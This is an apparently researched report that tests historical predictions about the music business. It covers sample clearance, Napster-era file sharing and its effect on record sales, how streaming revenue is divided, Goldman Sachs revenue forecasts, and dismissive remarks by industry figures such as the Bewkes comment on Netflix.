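| Claim | Who would lose | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Samples will displace players | Session musicians | Too vague to score |
| Mandatory clearance will end sample-based music | Hip-hop producers | Not borne out |
| Rap revives the records it samples (Stetsasonic, 1988) | Nobody | Borne out for samples in hits, but the gain is small |
| A sample will cost no more than replaying the passage (Sixth Circuit, 2005) | Nobody | Not borne out, on thin evidence |
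| Unlicensed sampling could hollow out commercial partnerships (Drücke, 2026) | Record companies and artists | Too vague to score |

The claim about players includes no number or date. Drum machines and synthesisers were replacing session musicians in the same years, so even a measured loss would have been hard to blame on sampling.

Sample-based music survived, since Schuster and his colleagues found 450 hits that used samples in the decade after *Bridgeport*. A narrower forecast, that albums built from a hundred or more samples would become rare, may well have been right. Testing it would require counting the samples per album before and after 1991 and allowing for changes in taste.

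The Sixth Circuit's forecast about prices assumed that a replayed passage is as good as the original, but producers who pay more for the original presumably think it is better. Replaying also doesn't reduce the price of permission to use the song, so the limit the judges expected could apply only to the licence for the recording. They also predicted that creativity would not suffer significantly, but that forecast is too vague to judge right or wrong.

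Drücke gave no figure either, and only a few months have passed since the ruling. His warning is also conditional on how generously later courts interpret "artistic dialogue".

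## MP3 sharing and the sales that would have happened without it

Record companies could demand a fee from a rapper who sampled two seconds of a song. From 1999 they faced millions of anonymous people who copied whole albums and had no record sales from which to pay a fee. The MP3 format shrank a song from 40 or 50 megabytes to 3 or 4, making it practical to send over the internet. Napster, a program by the college student Shawn Fanning, kept a central list of the songs on its users' computers and let users copy them directly from one another.

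Recorded-music revenue fell further and for longer during the years of MP3 sharing than it had in the home-taping years. MP3 sharing is therefore the record companies' strongest case, but how strong depends on what they would have sold without the sharing.

### Testimony from both sides

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Music on the Internet* (2001) records a hearing on 11 July 2000. Lars Ulrich, Metallica's drummer, testified that in 48 hours more than 300,000 Napster users had downloaded the band's songs 1.4 million times. He said that if music was free to download, "the music industry is not viable". Producers, engineers, studio owners and record-company staff would lose their jobs, he said, and "the diverse voices of the artists will disappear". He gave no date, so the deadline for his prediction is 2015.

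Metallica was suing Napster at the time. In his written statement, Ulrich complained first that Napster had taken the music without asking, and he put this loss of control ahead of lost income.

Hank Barry, Napster's chief executive, predicted the opposite. He said that Napster had nearly 20 million users and that record sales over the previous six months were more than 8% higher than a year earlier. He argued that the industry benefits whenever a new technology makes music easier to discover and share. His written statement quoted Jack Valenti's comparison of the video recorder to the Boston strangler as a warning against believing the industry. At a second hearing, in April 2001, Senator Patrick Leahy also expected the recorder's "history of success" to repeat, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Online Entertainment and Copyright Law* (2002). By then a court had ruled against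 Napster, but other sharing programs were taking its place.

Industry executives sometimes sounded more optimistic than Ulrich. Richard Parsons of AOL Time Warner, which owned the Warner labels, told the 2001 hearing that digital distribution would grow exponentially, but also that without effective copyright protection the only creative enterprises would be those run by governments or wealthy patrons. After the 2000 hearing, Hilary Rosen, head of the American record companies' trade association, called online music a "dynamic and vibrant marketplace", according to HITS Daily Double's *RIAA Responds to Senate Testimony*.

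The most precise forecast came from Stan Liebowitz, the economist who studied radio's effect on record sales. In a 2002 summary on the website Blogcritics, he used the term "annihilation hypothesis" for the claim that unchecked downloading would destroy the industry. He roughly estimated that downloads would reduce unit sales by about 20%, after which sales would level off. He had changed his mind twice as new figures came in.

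### Revenue after 1999

In *How much of the decline in sound recording sales*, Liebowitz (2014) compiled the figures below from trade-association data. They show the change since 1999, with revenue adjusted for inflation. Ten single tracks count as one album in the unit figures.

| Year | US units | US revenue | Revenue outside the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | −5% | −5% | −5% |
| 2002 | −23% | −20% | −16% |
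| 2005 | −26% | −31% | −33% |
| 2007 | −37% | −47% | −43% |
| 2008 | −46% | −59% | −47% |
| 2010 | −54% | −68% | −55% |
| 2013 | −54% | −70% | −62% |

American revenue passed the threshold for ruin in 2008 and revenue elsewhere passed it in 2010, both well before Ulrich's deadline. Before adjusting for inflation, revenue had fallen about 58% in the US and 46% elsewhere by 2013. The American trade association's totals, which also include some licensing income, fell from $14.6 billion in 1999 to about $7 billion in the mid-2010s. Subscriptions then raised them to $17.7 billion in 2024, a nominal record but still roughly 35% below 1999 after inflation.

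These figures may exaggerate the loss, for two reasons. The first is that they are based on what record companies shipped. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf (2007), in *The Effect of File Sharing on Record Sales*, point out that shipments fell by 301 million albums between 1999 and 2003, while sales to customers fell by only 99 million. Discount stores such as Wal-Mart were replacing record shops and may have kept smaller stocks. This difference matters a good deal for the early years, but shops could not have kept reducing their stocks for 14 years.

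Revenue was also at a peak in 1999. In *The effect of file sharing on record sales, revisited* (2016), Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf note that real American revenue rose by about 75% in the 1990s, after almost no sustained growth in the previous twenty years. But a 70% fall from that peak leaves revenue about 47% below its level before the boom, so a return to that level would not explain the whole decline.

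### Other reasons to buy fewer records

The sales that would have happened without MP3 sharing cannot be estimated by comparing markets or albums with and without it, because sharing reached every major market and almost every popular album within a few years. Government investigators could make that kind of comparison for theatre musicians, because some cinemas still needed an orchestra and others did not.

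Liebowitz uses an example to show how much the estimated effect of sharing depends on what sales would have been without it. A firm sells 10 CDs in the year sharing begins and 8 five years later. If sales would otherwise have grown by 4% a year, the firm would have sold 12.17, so sharing reduced its sales by 4.17 CDs, which is 208% of the measured decline. If sales would have fallen to 9 anyway, sharing reduced them by one CD, which is 50% of the decline. Liebowitz considers annual growth of 3.6% fairly typical of the three decades before Napster. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf think the 1990s were the anomaly and expect much less growth.

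The decline has several other possible explanations. One is that during the 1990s people were replacing their records and cassettes with CDs, which had to end eventually. The end of that replacement could have returned revenue to its level before the boom, but it doesn't explain well why revenue fell to almost half that level.

Films and games were also competing for customers' money. Between 1999 and 2003 Americans' annual spending rose by more than $5 billion on DVDs and video cassettes and by $3 billion on video games, while album sales fell by $2.6 billion. Liebowitz had argued in 2002 that films could not have replaced much listening, because people spent about 45 minutes a day on recorded music and only 9 on prerecorded films. But time seems to be the wrong measure, since someone who spends $20 on a DVD has $20 less for CDs, however briefly they watch it. Still, the national totals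 don't show that the people buying DVDs were the ones who had stopped buying albums.

The switch to single tracks is harder to rule out as a cause of the fall in sales. Apple's iTunes store opened in the US in 2003, and Apple required record companies to sell the songs on an album separately. Liebowitz argues that sharing must have caused the continued fall in units sold, because cheaper digital music should have made units rise. But the fall could have come from either sharing or the switch to single tracks. By his count, a customer who used to buy a ten-song album for its two good songs, and now buys only those two, buys 80% fewer units without having copied anything.

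The recession that began in 2008 can explain only the later losses, since American revenue had already fallen by 47% in 2007.

### German school holidays

Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf were the first to study the question with records of actual downloads. They obtained the logs of two servers on OpenNap, a descendant of Napster, for 17 weeks in late 2002, and compared the 260,889 songs that American users copied with the weekly sales of 680 albums.

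Popular albums attract both buyers and downloaders, so simply comparing albums would make it look as if downloading increased sales. Economists get round this with an instrument, something that changes the amount of downloading but doesn't affect sales in any other way. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf used German school holidays. German users supplied many of the files that Americans copied, and when German pupils were at home, Americans could download faster and did so more often. The holidays gave Americans no other reason to buy or not buy a CD.

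They found that the effect of downloads on sales was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Even their least precise estimates ruled out a loss of more than 24.1 million albums in 2002, which was 3% of sales and less than a third of that year's decline. According to Harvard Magazine's *Upside for Downloads*, an early version of the study put the worst case at one lost CD for every 5,000 songs downloaded. At ten songs to an album, that is one lost sale for every 500 albums downloaded, a displacement rate of 0.2%.

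They supported this with simpler tests, such as comparing the share of albums sold in summer before and after Napster appeared. About 12% of American file sharers stopped in summer, when students left their fast campus connections. If sharing hurt sales, summer's share of annual album sales should therefore have risen. It rose only from an average of 37.0% before Napster to 37.2% after. But this test could easily have missed even a serious loss. If sharing cut sales by 20% for most of the year, and the loss was 12% smaller in summer (17.6%), the summer share would rise to only about 37.7%. It had already varied between 36.4% and 37.8% before Napster.

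American households without a computer, which could hardly have been sharing files, spent 43% less on CDs in 2004 than such households had in 1999. This doesn't establish that sales would have fallen without file sharing, because many families bought their first computer in those years. Those still without one in 2004 were probably older and poorer than the 1999 group, and may never have bought many CDs.

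In *Why the Oberholzer-Gee/Strumpf Article on File Sharing Is Not Credible* (2016), Liebowitz attacked the article's main result. He calculated that German holidays added less than 0.2% to the files available to Americans, far too little to have a measurable effect on their downloading. He also complained that Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf had never made their download data public. They replied that Germans made up 13.5% of the users in their logs and 12.6% in an independent count, and that the share of German pupils on holiday could swing from none to all within two weeks. Their reply answers the suggestion that there were too few Germans in the networks to matter, but it doesn't establish how many extra files Germans supplied during a holiday, which outsiders can't check without the data.

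Even with a perfect instrument, the method can't detect every lost sale, because it compares weeks in which people download an album more with weeks in which they download it less. Someone who decides that music is now free and stops going to record shops will buy fewer albums of every kind in every week, whether or not German schools are on holiday. As with radio, the effect on one record may differ from the effect on the whole market. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf tested for this loss of customers, partly by checking whether the most downloaded genres had lost the most sales by 2005. They found no such pattern, but the margin of error was too wide to rule out a very large loss.

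### Three meanings of 20%

In their 2016 article, Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf accepted that most studies find some lost sales. They gave about 20% as a typical displacement rate and inferred that something other than sharing must have had a large influence. Liebowitz had already objected that their earlier survey of the literature confused three quantities: the fraction of downloads that replace a purchase, the percentage by which sharing reduces sales, and the fraction of the total decline that sharing explains. A 20% reduction in sales, for example, would explain nearly all of the American decline in 2002.

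He converted twelve studies that found harm to the third measure. This table shows seven of them.

| Data | Share of the decline due to sharing |
|---|---|
| Survey in seven European countries, 2001 | 190% |
| Sales in 16 countries, 1998–2002 | 125% |
| US household spending, 1997–2002 | 20–40% |
| US household spending, to 2003 | 45% |
| US students, 2003–04 | 35% or 140%, depending on the method |
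| International sales, 1997–2008 | 58–92% |
| US students, 2008–09 | 66% |

By his count, 7.5 of the twelve attribute the whole decline to sharing (a study with two results counts as half). Two of those 7.5 are his own, and without them the count is 5.5 out of ten. Many of the studies used internet access in place of a direct measure of sharing, so they may attribute to sharing sales that were lost because of other things people did online. For example, Seung-Hyun Hong reached the 20–40% estimate by comparing households with and without the internet and allowing for changes in who belonged to each group. Hong's earlier work, which didn't allow for those changes, attributed the whole decline to the internet.

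The conversion for the last row appears to contain a mistake. The economist Joel Waldfogel surveyed American students and found that 27% of the songs they downloaded replaced a purchase. They downloaded 6.7 songs for every 5.5 they bought, so the lost purchases equalled about 33% of actual ones. Liebowitz divided the 33% by the 50% fall in American sales since 1999 to get 66%. But the 33% is a share of purchases in 2008–09, when sales were half their 1999 level. As a share of 1999 sales it is about 16%, which explains a third of the decline. This matters much less for the early studies, because sales were still fairly close to their 1999 level then.

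This weakens the case for the years after 2005, for which the evidence was already limited. Only two of the twelve studies use data from those years, though most of the loss came then. Liebowitz himself warned against drawing firm conclusions from two studies.

*Do Copyright Professors Pay Attention To Economists?* (Hughes and Smith, 2024) has the best count of studies on the broader question of whether sharing caused any harm. It lists 34 peer-reviewed studies of online piracy from 2003 to 2020, covering films, books and television as well as music. Of these, 29 found that piracy reduced legitimate sales and five did not. Law reviews nevertheless cited the five more often than the 29, mostly because of 110 citations to Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf. A lawyer reading those reviews could easily have concluded that economists were evenly divided.

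The studies that disagree tend to use different methods. Those that follow individual albums usually find that sharing displaced few or no sales, while surveys of people find much more displacement. Survey results can be biased because people who download a lot may differ from others in ways that are hard to measure. But a survey can detect somebody who has given up buying music, which an album study may miss. Most economists who studied the question concluded that sharing did real harm. They agree much less about the size of that harm, especially after 2005.

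### New music after Napster

Ulrich's warning that diverse voices would disappear is a claim about output, not sales. Waldfogel tested it in *Copyright Protection, Technological Change, and the Quality of New Products* (2012), using three measures of quality. One counted how many albums from each year critics later included in their lists of the best. The other two used sales and radio play to measure how well each year's music lasted, adjusting for the usual loss of interest as songs get older. None of the three fell after 1999, and the two based on sales and radio play suggested an improvement. Waldfogel and Luis Aguiar later reported that the number of new recordings roughly tripled between 2000 and 2008.

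Waldfogel's explanation is that the technology that cut revenue also made music much cheaper to record and distribute. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf add that new bands are so unlikely to succeed that they can expect to earn almost nothing from records with or without sharing, so sharing barely affects the decision to start. Higher revenue could still have paid for more music, or for expensive projects that nobody made. In *Responding to Piracy*, a review of research on media in general, Danaher, Smith and Telang (2016) report some evidence that piracy reduces the supply of new works. For recorded music, the prediction that voices would disappear is "not borne out".

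### Labels, shops, performers and listeners

For record companies, the prediction of ruin is "borne out". They eventually lost well over half their revenue, and no other single explanation accounts for the loss as well as sharing does. This verdict is less certain than the one for theatre musicians, because sharing may explain less than half of what happened after 2005. It also depends on counting a loss of half as ruin. Ulrich's word "viable", taken literally, was wrong because the companies survived.

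The optimists did worse. Barry's and Leahy's forecasts are "not borne out", because sales fell and nearly every study found that sharing either reduced them or made no difference. Liebowitz mentions one exception, a 2007 study for a Canadian ministry that found an increase, but a revised version published in 2010 found no effect in the same data. Liebowitz's forecast of a 20% loss followed by a levelling-off seemed about right until 2005, when American unit sales were 26% below their 1999 level, but they fell by more than a third over the next five years.

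Ulrich did not mention record shops in his list of threatened jobs. The shops sold only physical copies. By 2013 total revenue, including downloads and subscriptions, was down 70%, so sales of physical copies must have fallen by at least that much. Tower Records, which had sent a witness to the 2001 hearing, closed its American shops in 2006. The verdict for shops is "loss occurred but cause disputed", because discount stores and licensed downloads would have taken much of their trade even without file sharing.

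The claim that performers would be ruined is "too vague to score" without a total for royalties, advances and concert fees. Artists who earned substantial royalties, as Metallica did, lost income when sales fell. But Roger McGuinn, who co-founded the Byrds, told the 2000 hearing that he had made more than 25 records and in most cases received only a modest advance. He made his living from concerts and welcomed MP3.com, a website that paid him half of gross sales. One study of American album sales found that sharing hurt famous artists and helped unknown ones, but a later and larger study found that it hurt the smaller artists.

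Listeners gained, at least in the short term. Rafael Rob and Waldfogel estimated that downloading was worth about $70 to each student in their 2003 survey. Of this, $45 was a net gain to society, and the remaining $25 or so came at the sellers' expense. A study for the Dutch government estimated that listeners gained around €200 million a year, while record companies and publishers lost at most €100 million. BPI, the British record companies' trade body, included both estimates in *The Impact of Illegal Downloading on Music Purchasing* (2009), a list it compiled to show that sharing was hurting sales.

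## Streaming and how the money was divided

In 2013, several well-known musicians attacked the subscription service Spotify. The world's record companies took in $13.3 billion that year, according to *Global Music Report 2025* (2025) from IFPI, their international trade body. IFPI's *Global Music Report 2026* (2026) puts their 2025 revenue at $31.7 billion. After adjusting for American inflation, revenue grew about 70% in those 12 years. Streaming brought in 69.6% of the 2025 total. But the musicians had mostly complained about who got the money, which total revenue doesn't show.

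### One month's fee

*Music in the Air* (Yang, Terry and colleagues, 2016), a Goldman Sachs report for investors, estimates that a streaming service keeps about 30% of its revenue, while record labels get 55% to 60% and publishers about 10%. A $10 monthly fee splits into roughly $3 for the service, $6 for the label and $1 for the publisher. The publisher typically pays half of its $1 to the songwriter. The performer's share of the label's $6 depends on the contract. With a 20% royalty, the performer gets $1.20 and the label keeps $4.80.

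A streaming service pools its subscribers' fees and divides them according to each recording's share of all plays, so some of a subscriber's money can go to musicians that subscriber didn't play. If a million subscribers each pay $10 a month and play an average of 1,000 tracks, and the service pays out $7 million, each play earns 0.7 cents. A subscriber who plays 400 tracks that month, all by the same band, generates $2.80 for that music. The recordings earn $2.40, of which a band with a 20% royalty gets 48 cents. The other $4.20 of the subscriber's $7 goes to music that other people played. If the subscriber had bought the band's album instead, everything left after the shop's cut would have gone to the band's own label and publishers.

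The 0.7 cents is the result of dividing the pool among all plays, not a set price, so it falls whenever people listen more for the same fee. A new song adds nothing to the pool unless it attracts subscribers or advertisers, so its plays mostly reduce what everyone else earns.

The band may not receive its 48 cents. The musician Tom Gray told a UK parliamentary committee that artists are often in debt to their labels, because they repay the advance and other costs only out of their own royalty. If a band with a 20% royalty has $100,000 to repay, the label must collect $500,000 before the band gets any more money. The label's own 80% share of that is $400,000.

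The law also affects the performer's share. The compulsory licence for internet radio guarantees featured artists 45% of the recording royalties, but on-demand services, which let listeners choose the song, negotiate their own terms with the labels. Yang and colleagues estimate that American performers get 40% of all royalties from online radio and only 11% from on-demand streaming. On-demand services pay out more of their revenue in royalties, about 70% compared with 45% at the online radio service Pandora. By these figures, performers get about 18% of Pandora's radio revenue and under 8% of an on-demand service's revenue, so an on-demand service has to earn more than twice as much to pay them the same amount. Yang and colleagues expected on-demand services to earn enough to leave performers better off.

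### What musicians predicted in 2013

In July 2013 Thom Yorke, Radiohead's singer, and producer Nigel Godrich removed their solo albums and the album by their group Atoms for Peace from Spotify. The Christian Science Monitor's *Thom Yorke vs. Spotify* quotes Yorke's prediction that new artists discovered there would not get paid, while shareholders would soon make a lot of money. Godrich called the service "bad for new music", according to Complete Music Update, and was also suspicious of the major labels, which owned shares in Spotify. In The Register (2013), he acknowledged that Spotify itself was not yet profitable, but argued that the aim was to establish the model.

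Yorke was speaking for new artists, not himself, and was not asking for a law. But Fortune's *Spotify claims it reduces music piracy* (2013) noted that a few days later he announced a deal with Soundhalo, a start-up that streamed live performances. That October he called Spotify "the last desperate fart of a dying corpse", which The Conversation's *Sorry Radiohead, music is a dog not a god* interpreted as calling the service a dinosaur.

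The same month, David Byrne, formerly of Talking Heads, wrote in the Guardian that the internet would "suck the creative content out of the whole world until nothing is left". Gizmodo's *David Byrne* replied that Byrne was a great musician and a terrible futurist. According to Exclaim!'s *David Byrne Pens Op-Ed Slamming Music Streaming Services*, Byrne also said that major-label artists got 15% or 20% of the earnings, and calculated that the two members of Daft Punk had made about $13,000 each from more than 100 million plays of "Get Lucky".

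This figure looks too low. Spotify said it paid an average of 0.60 to 0.84 cents a play, so 100 million plays would bring in $600,000 to $840,000. If 90% of that was for the recording and the duo's royalty was 15% to 20%, they would have made $40,000 to $76,000 each. Lower rates in some countries, or payments to the other performers on the song, could explain part of the difference. Even $76,000 each is modest for one of the biggest hits of the year, though the song also sold as a download.

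Spotify's director of economics, Will Page, reported in 2013 that artists on the service suffered less piracy and sold more than artists who stayed off it. But artists chose whether to join, and those who didn't may have differed in other ways, so the comparison can't show that Spotify caused the difference.

### Lost sales

Record companies had reason to worry about download sales, which brought them $4.1 billion in 2013, compared with $1.3 billion from streaming. But the best-known complaint came from an artist, Taylor Swift, who removed her albums from Spotify in 2014. She had written in the Wall Street Journal that streaming had helped to shrink paid album sales "drastically". Spotify's chief executive, Daniel Ek, replied that the company had paid out $2 billion since 2008 and was promoting sales, according to the John Locke Foundation's *Spotify and the Music Industry* (2015).

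Aguiar and Waldfogel tested both positions in *Streaming Reaches Flood Stage*. They found that every 137 plays on Spotify displaced the sale of one track, so Swift was right that streaming was a substitute for buying. Streaming also displaced piracy, as Spotify had said. A track sale brought the industry 82 cents, while 137 plays at 0.7 cents each brought in 96 cents. They concluded that streaming had left the industry's revenue roughly unchanged. In Digitopoly's *Getting Our Name on a Billboard* (2015), Waldfogel agreed with a critic at Billboard that newspaper headlines had lost the study's nuance.

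Individual artists can gain or lose a lot even when the industry's total revenue stays the same. When a fan buys a track, the industry gets 82 cents however often the fan plays it. On Spotify, the fan has to play the track 117 times for the industry to earn as much. Streaming therefore shifts money from music that people buy but seldom play to music that they play repeatedly.

By 2025, downloads and other minor digital formats brought in about $0.8 billion, roughly 86% less than downloads alone had in 2013, adjusted for inflation. Any 2013 prediction that streaming would ruin the download business therefore counts as "borne out". But the companies that sold the downloads also owned the recordings people were streaming, and they earned far more from streaming than they lost on downloads.

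### An investment bank's forecasts

Goldman Sachs has published forecasts of music revenue since 2016. They include dates and amounts, so they are much easier to check than Yorke's or Byrne's. In the first report, Yang and colleagues expected streaming payments to labels to grow by 30% a year and reach $11 billion in 2020. The payments grew by about 37% a year and reached $12.6 billion. Yang and colleagues also expected revenue from recorded music to regain its 1999 peak by 2027. Without adjusting for inflation, it did so in 2021, six years early, but after adjusting for American inflation, revenue in 2025 was still about 25% below its 1999 level.

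The table below compares the bank's forecasts of growth in total recorded-music revenue with actual growth. Growth rates are a fairer test than dollar totals because IFPI recalculates earlier years at new exchange rates. For example, IFPI reported 2019 revenue as $20.2 billion at the time but as $18.5 billion in its 2025 report. The forecasts for 2020 to 2022 come from Bellini, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Music in the Air*, and the 2023 forecast comes from Goldman Sachs' *Music streaming services are on the cusp of major structural change*. The rest come from Music Business Worldwide's *Emerging markets, superfans, and price rises*.

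| Year | When the bank made the forecast | Forecast growth | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Before the pandemic | 8% | 7% |
| 2020 | May 2020 | 3% | 7% |
| 2021 | May 2020 | 9% | 19% |
| 2022 | May 2020 | 9% | 9% |
| 2023 | 2023 | 7.5% | 10% |
| 2024 | 2024 | 8.9% | 4.8% |
| 2025 | 2024 | 8.8% | 6.4% |
| 2025 | June 2025 | 5.8% | 6.4% |

Most of Goldman Sachs's forecasts for 2020 to 2023 were too low, although the bank may have had a business interest in optimistic ones. It warned readers that it did business with companies it wrote about, and its first report recommended buying shares in Sony and in Vivendi, which owned Universal Music. Its forecasts became too high only after several good years. Magnetic Magazine's *Slower Streaming Growth Prompts Goldman Sachs to Revise Music Projections* (2025) reported that the bank then cut its 2025 forecast from $33.9 billion to $31.4 billion,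 which was slightly too low.

Goldman Sachs's forecasts for 2030 have changed much more. The first was $35.5 billion. The bank raised it to $41 billion in 2017, according to The Music Network's *streaming to push music industry value to $41b by 2030*, and to $45 billion two years later, according to *Goldman Sachs 'Music in the Air' report* (Gupte, 2019). By 2022 it was $52.3 billion, according to Loudest's *Goldman Sachs predicts that total music revenue to double*. The bank lowered its recorded-music forecasts again in 2024. From the 2025 total, revenue would need to grow by only 2.3% a year to reach the first of these figures, which is probably too low, and by 10.5% a year to reach the highest, which is probably too high.

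The 2017 forecast also included 847 million paying subscribers by 2030. IFPI counted 837 million users of paid accounts in 2025, so the bank's figure was nearly reached about five years early. Revenue did not keep up because the average subscriber paid less than the bank expected. Bellini and colleagues had already cut their estimate of annual revenue per subscriber in 2030 from $48 to $44, citing family plans, bundles and growth in poorer countries.

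### What British artists earned

The best official evidence on artists' earnings comes from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which studied music streaming in 2022. Its *Music and streaming final report executive summary* found that the number of artists releasing music rose from 200,000 in 2014 to 400,000 in 2020, and that the top 0.4% of artists accounted for over 60% of streams. *CMA publishes initial findings on music streaming*, a summary of the interim findings by the legal society SCL, adds that a million streams a month could earn an artist around £12,000 a year.

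British listeners played 138 billion streams in 2021. At a tenth of a penny per stream, artists would have earned about £138 million from them.

| Artists | Number | Share of UK streams | Average income from UK streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.4% | 1,600 | 60% | about £52,000 a year |
| Everyone else | 398,400 | 40% | about £140 a year |

The table uses the same rate per stream for every artist, although stars can usually negotiate better contracts. It also leaves out streams in other countries. A few artists in the lower group will have earned thousands of pounds, so most of the others earned less than £140.

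The CMA did not find that record companies were keeping the difference as profit. According to its *Music Streaming Executive Summary*, the three major labels' music made up over 70% of UK streams, but the regulator concluded that sustained excess profits did not determine artists' incomes. It also found that subscription prices fell by more than 20% in real terms between 2009 and 2021. Even if every artist's royalty doubled, the average in the lower group would be only £280 a year. Gray similarly told Parliament that there was a bigger problem however the industry divided the money.

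Newer figures suggest that signed artists are getting a somewhat larger share. IFPI reports that payments to artists rose from 31.0% of the three majors' revenue in 2016 to 35.5% in 2024, not counting music that the majors only distribute. This is hard to reconcile with the estimate by Yang and colleagues, which implies that American performers got about 13% of what on-demand services paid for recordings, though IFPI may be counting advances and other payments as well as royalties. Because IFPI's figure is a share of total revenue, it would rise just as much if all the extra money went to a few stars. The services have begun to change how they divide the pool, but Goldman Sachs' *Music in the Air* (2024) predicted no immediate financial effect.

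### Shrinking, earning less and starting out

People who argue about the 2013 warnings often treat three claims as one: that the industry would shrink, that the typical musician would earn less, and that new artists would be unable to get started.

The claim that the industry would shrink counts as "not borne out", even though its 15-year period runs until 2028, because revenue would have to fall by about 70% in the remaining three years to reach half its 2013 level. Yorke's remark about a corpse was more an insult than a forecast, but if he meant that recorded music was dying, he was wrong.

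The claim about the typical musician is "too vague to score", mainly because the number of musicians changed so much. According to SCL's summary, the industry's income stayed broadly stable while the number of artists doubled. That would cut average income per artist by about half, which is the threshold for ruin. But the average also halves if ten musicians who each earn £1,000 are joined by ten who earn nothing, even though the first ten still earn as much as before. A fair test would follow the same musicians from 2013 onwards and include their other income. The 40 highest-earning artists got 80% of their income from touring and only 16% from recordings, according to figures that Yang and colleagues cite. The split may be quite different for an obscure band.

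New artists were able to start, so the third claim is "not borne out", and neither is Byrne's prediction that nothing creative would be left. About 200,000 more artists were releasing music in 2020 than in 2014, partly because they no longer needed a studio or a label. Yorke's narrower prediction, that new artists would not get paid, is literally false, since they are paid something. If he meant that they could not live on it, he was right about nearly all of them. But new bands could also expect to earn almost nothing from records before streaming, and he did not say how many would have made a living without Spotify.

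Streaming does put new artists at one disadvantage that CDs did not. Someone who bought an old album in 1995 paid once and could play it for 20 years without taking money from new bands. On a streaming service, every play of an old song takes a share of that month's royalty pool. In 2021, 86% of UK streams were of music more than a year old, which left 14% of the money for everything released in the past year.

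## Industry figures who saw no threat

In 1995 a German team led by Karlheinz Brandenburg showed the MP3 format at an audio engineers' trade fair in Paris. The six scientists at the booth had a program for making sound files, a home computer to play them on and a hand-held player. An executive from Philips, the electronics company that had introduced the cassette, told them, "There will never be a commercial MP3 player." Stephen Witt describes this exchange in his book *How Music Got Free*, and the public radio station WOSU repeats it in *Digital Suicide*, a piece on the book.

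Industry figures who saw no threat from new technology were wrong by 1999 at the latest. That year, a US appeals court rejected the record industry's attempt to stop sales of the Rio, an early portable music player, according to *Is the Sky Falling on the Content Industries?* (2011) by the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley.

### What a list of false alarms leaves out

Any assessment of how well an industry predicts its future has to count both its false alarms and the cases of ruin it failed to predict, because the value of its warnings depends partly on what happened when it gave none.

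A list of false alarms can't show whether a trade's warnings are useful, because that also depends on what happened with the technologies it ignored. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trade meets 20 new technologies and predicts ruin from ten of them, correctly in two cases and wrongly in eight. If the ten it ignored all turn out to be harmless, the trade predicts ruin too often, but it spotted every real danger and its next warning deserves attention. If two of the ten it ignored also bring ruin, then ruin is just as common without a warning as with one, and the warnings are worthless.

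False alarms are also easier to find than missed threats. People who want a law give their warnings at hearings, which are transcribed. Hardly anyone asks to testify that they are not worried, and people in an industry can overlook a danger without anyone mentioning it.

Collections of foolish dismissals are biased, since people mostly repeat the ones that turned out wrong. Few people would quote someone who correctly dismissed digital audio tape, Sony's MiniDisc or DivX (a rival to the DVD), which Lemley mentions among the products that flopped.

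A mistaken dismissal also doesn't always mean that the industry failed to foresee a threat. The Philips executive was wrong about a product. Even if nobody at the Paris fair predicted the ruin that followed, record companies did, and they were suing over MP3 players and then Napster before most of their losses came.

### Quotations with weak sources

The Philips remark is weak evidence. The executive is unnamed, the book came out 20 years after the fair, and the people most likely to remember the remark were the engineers it had insulted. It suggests that somebody at Philips was sceptical, but it can't show what the company thought, let alone what the record business thought.

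Other famous dismissals are less well documented. Lists of bad predictions often include the claim that associates of the American radio pioneer David Sarnoff told him in the 1920s that a "wireless music box" had no imaginable commercial value. The lists don't name the speaker or cite a document. They also quote Harry Warner of Warner Brothers asking who the hell wanted to hear actors talk. In a longer version, Warner adds that the music is the big advantage of sound film. If he said that, he was wrong about dialogue but recognised the value of recorded film music, which would put theatre orchestras out of work.

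Alarms have the same problem. Lemley is careful to say that the painter Paul Delaroche "reportedly" declared painting dead when he saw his first daguerreotype, an early kind of photograph. He is less careful with Sousa, who he writes argued that the machines threatened "the entire body politic". His footnote shows that the quoted words come from a 2009 article on the website Ars Technica, whose writer was summarising Sousa.

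Apple's Steve Jobs told Rolling Stone in December 2003 that the subscription model of buying music was "bankrupt". He was criticizing a competitor, since Apple had opened its download store that year. His dismissal was not borne out, as streaming brought in about two-thirds of US recorded-music revenue in 2017.

Record companies in the 1920s and record shops in the 1990s are harder to accuse of complacency. The companies drew up contracts to keep their major artists off the radio, and the shops objected when Capitol planned to sell a single Duran Duran song online. Some individuals in both trades may have been unconcerned, but the companies and shops would not have done this if they had seen no threat.

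### Netflix and the Albanian army

Speaking to the New York Times in December 2010, Jeff Bewkes, the chief executive of the film and television company Time Warner, compared Netflix's chances with those of the Albanian army conquering the world, and said, "I don't think so." TheWrap's *Jeff Bewkes on Netflix?* adds that, the week before, he had told an investment bank's conference that Netflix lacked the money to compete.

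Bewkes had a better argument than the joke suggests. He thought that media companies had been experimenting, and that Netflix would struggle once those companies charged full price. In 2008 Netflix got the right to stream Sony and Disney films through a deal with the cable channel Starz, for an estimated $25 million. Engadget's *CE Oh no he didn't!* (2010) reported that the deal would expire in 2011 and could cost as much as $250 million a year to renew.

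But Time Warner was one of those companies, so he could help make his forecast come true by asking for more money. CBS News' *Why Media Conglomerates Underestimate Netflix at Their Peril* interpreted the remark as "fighting words" before the licence talks. Like Sousa in his essay, he had something to gain, in this case a higher price.

The joke is "too vague to score" as a forecast. Bewkes's more specific claim, that Netflix's best days were ending, is "not borne out". Netflix was worth $268 billion by March 2024, according to Fortune (2024).

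Bewkes also took Netflix more seriously than the joke implies. Home Media Magazine reported his complaint that services charging $8 a month left studios with very thin margins, and that giving them popular films and programmes too early hurt disc sales and pay television. He seems to have considered Netflix weak but still able to take sales from his better-paying customers.

Netflix had also changed its business. VentureBeat noted that media companies had not minded when Netflix mailed DVDs, but that its success in streaming surprised some of them. An executive who had correctly judged the threat from the DVD service might not have thought to reassess Netflix once it began streaming.

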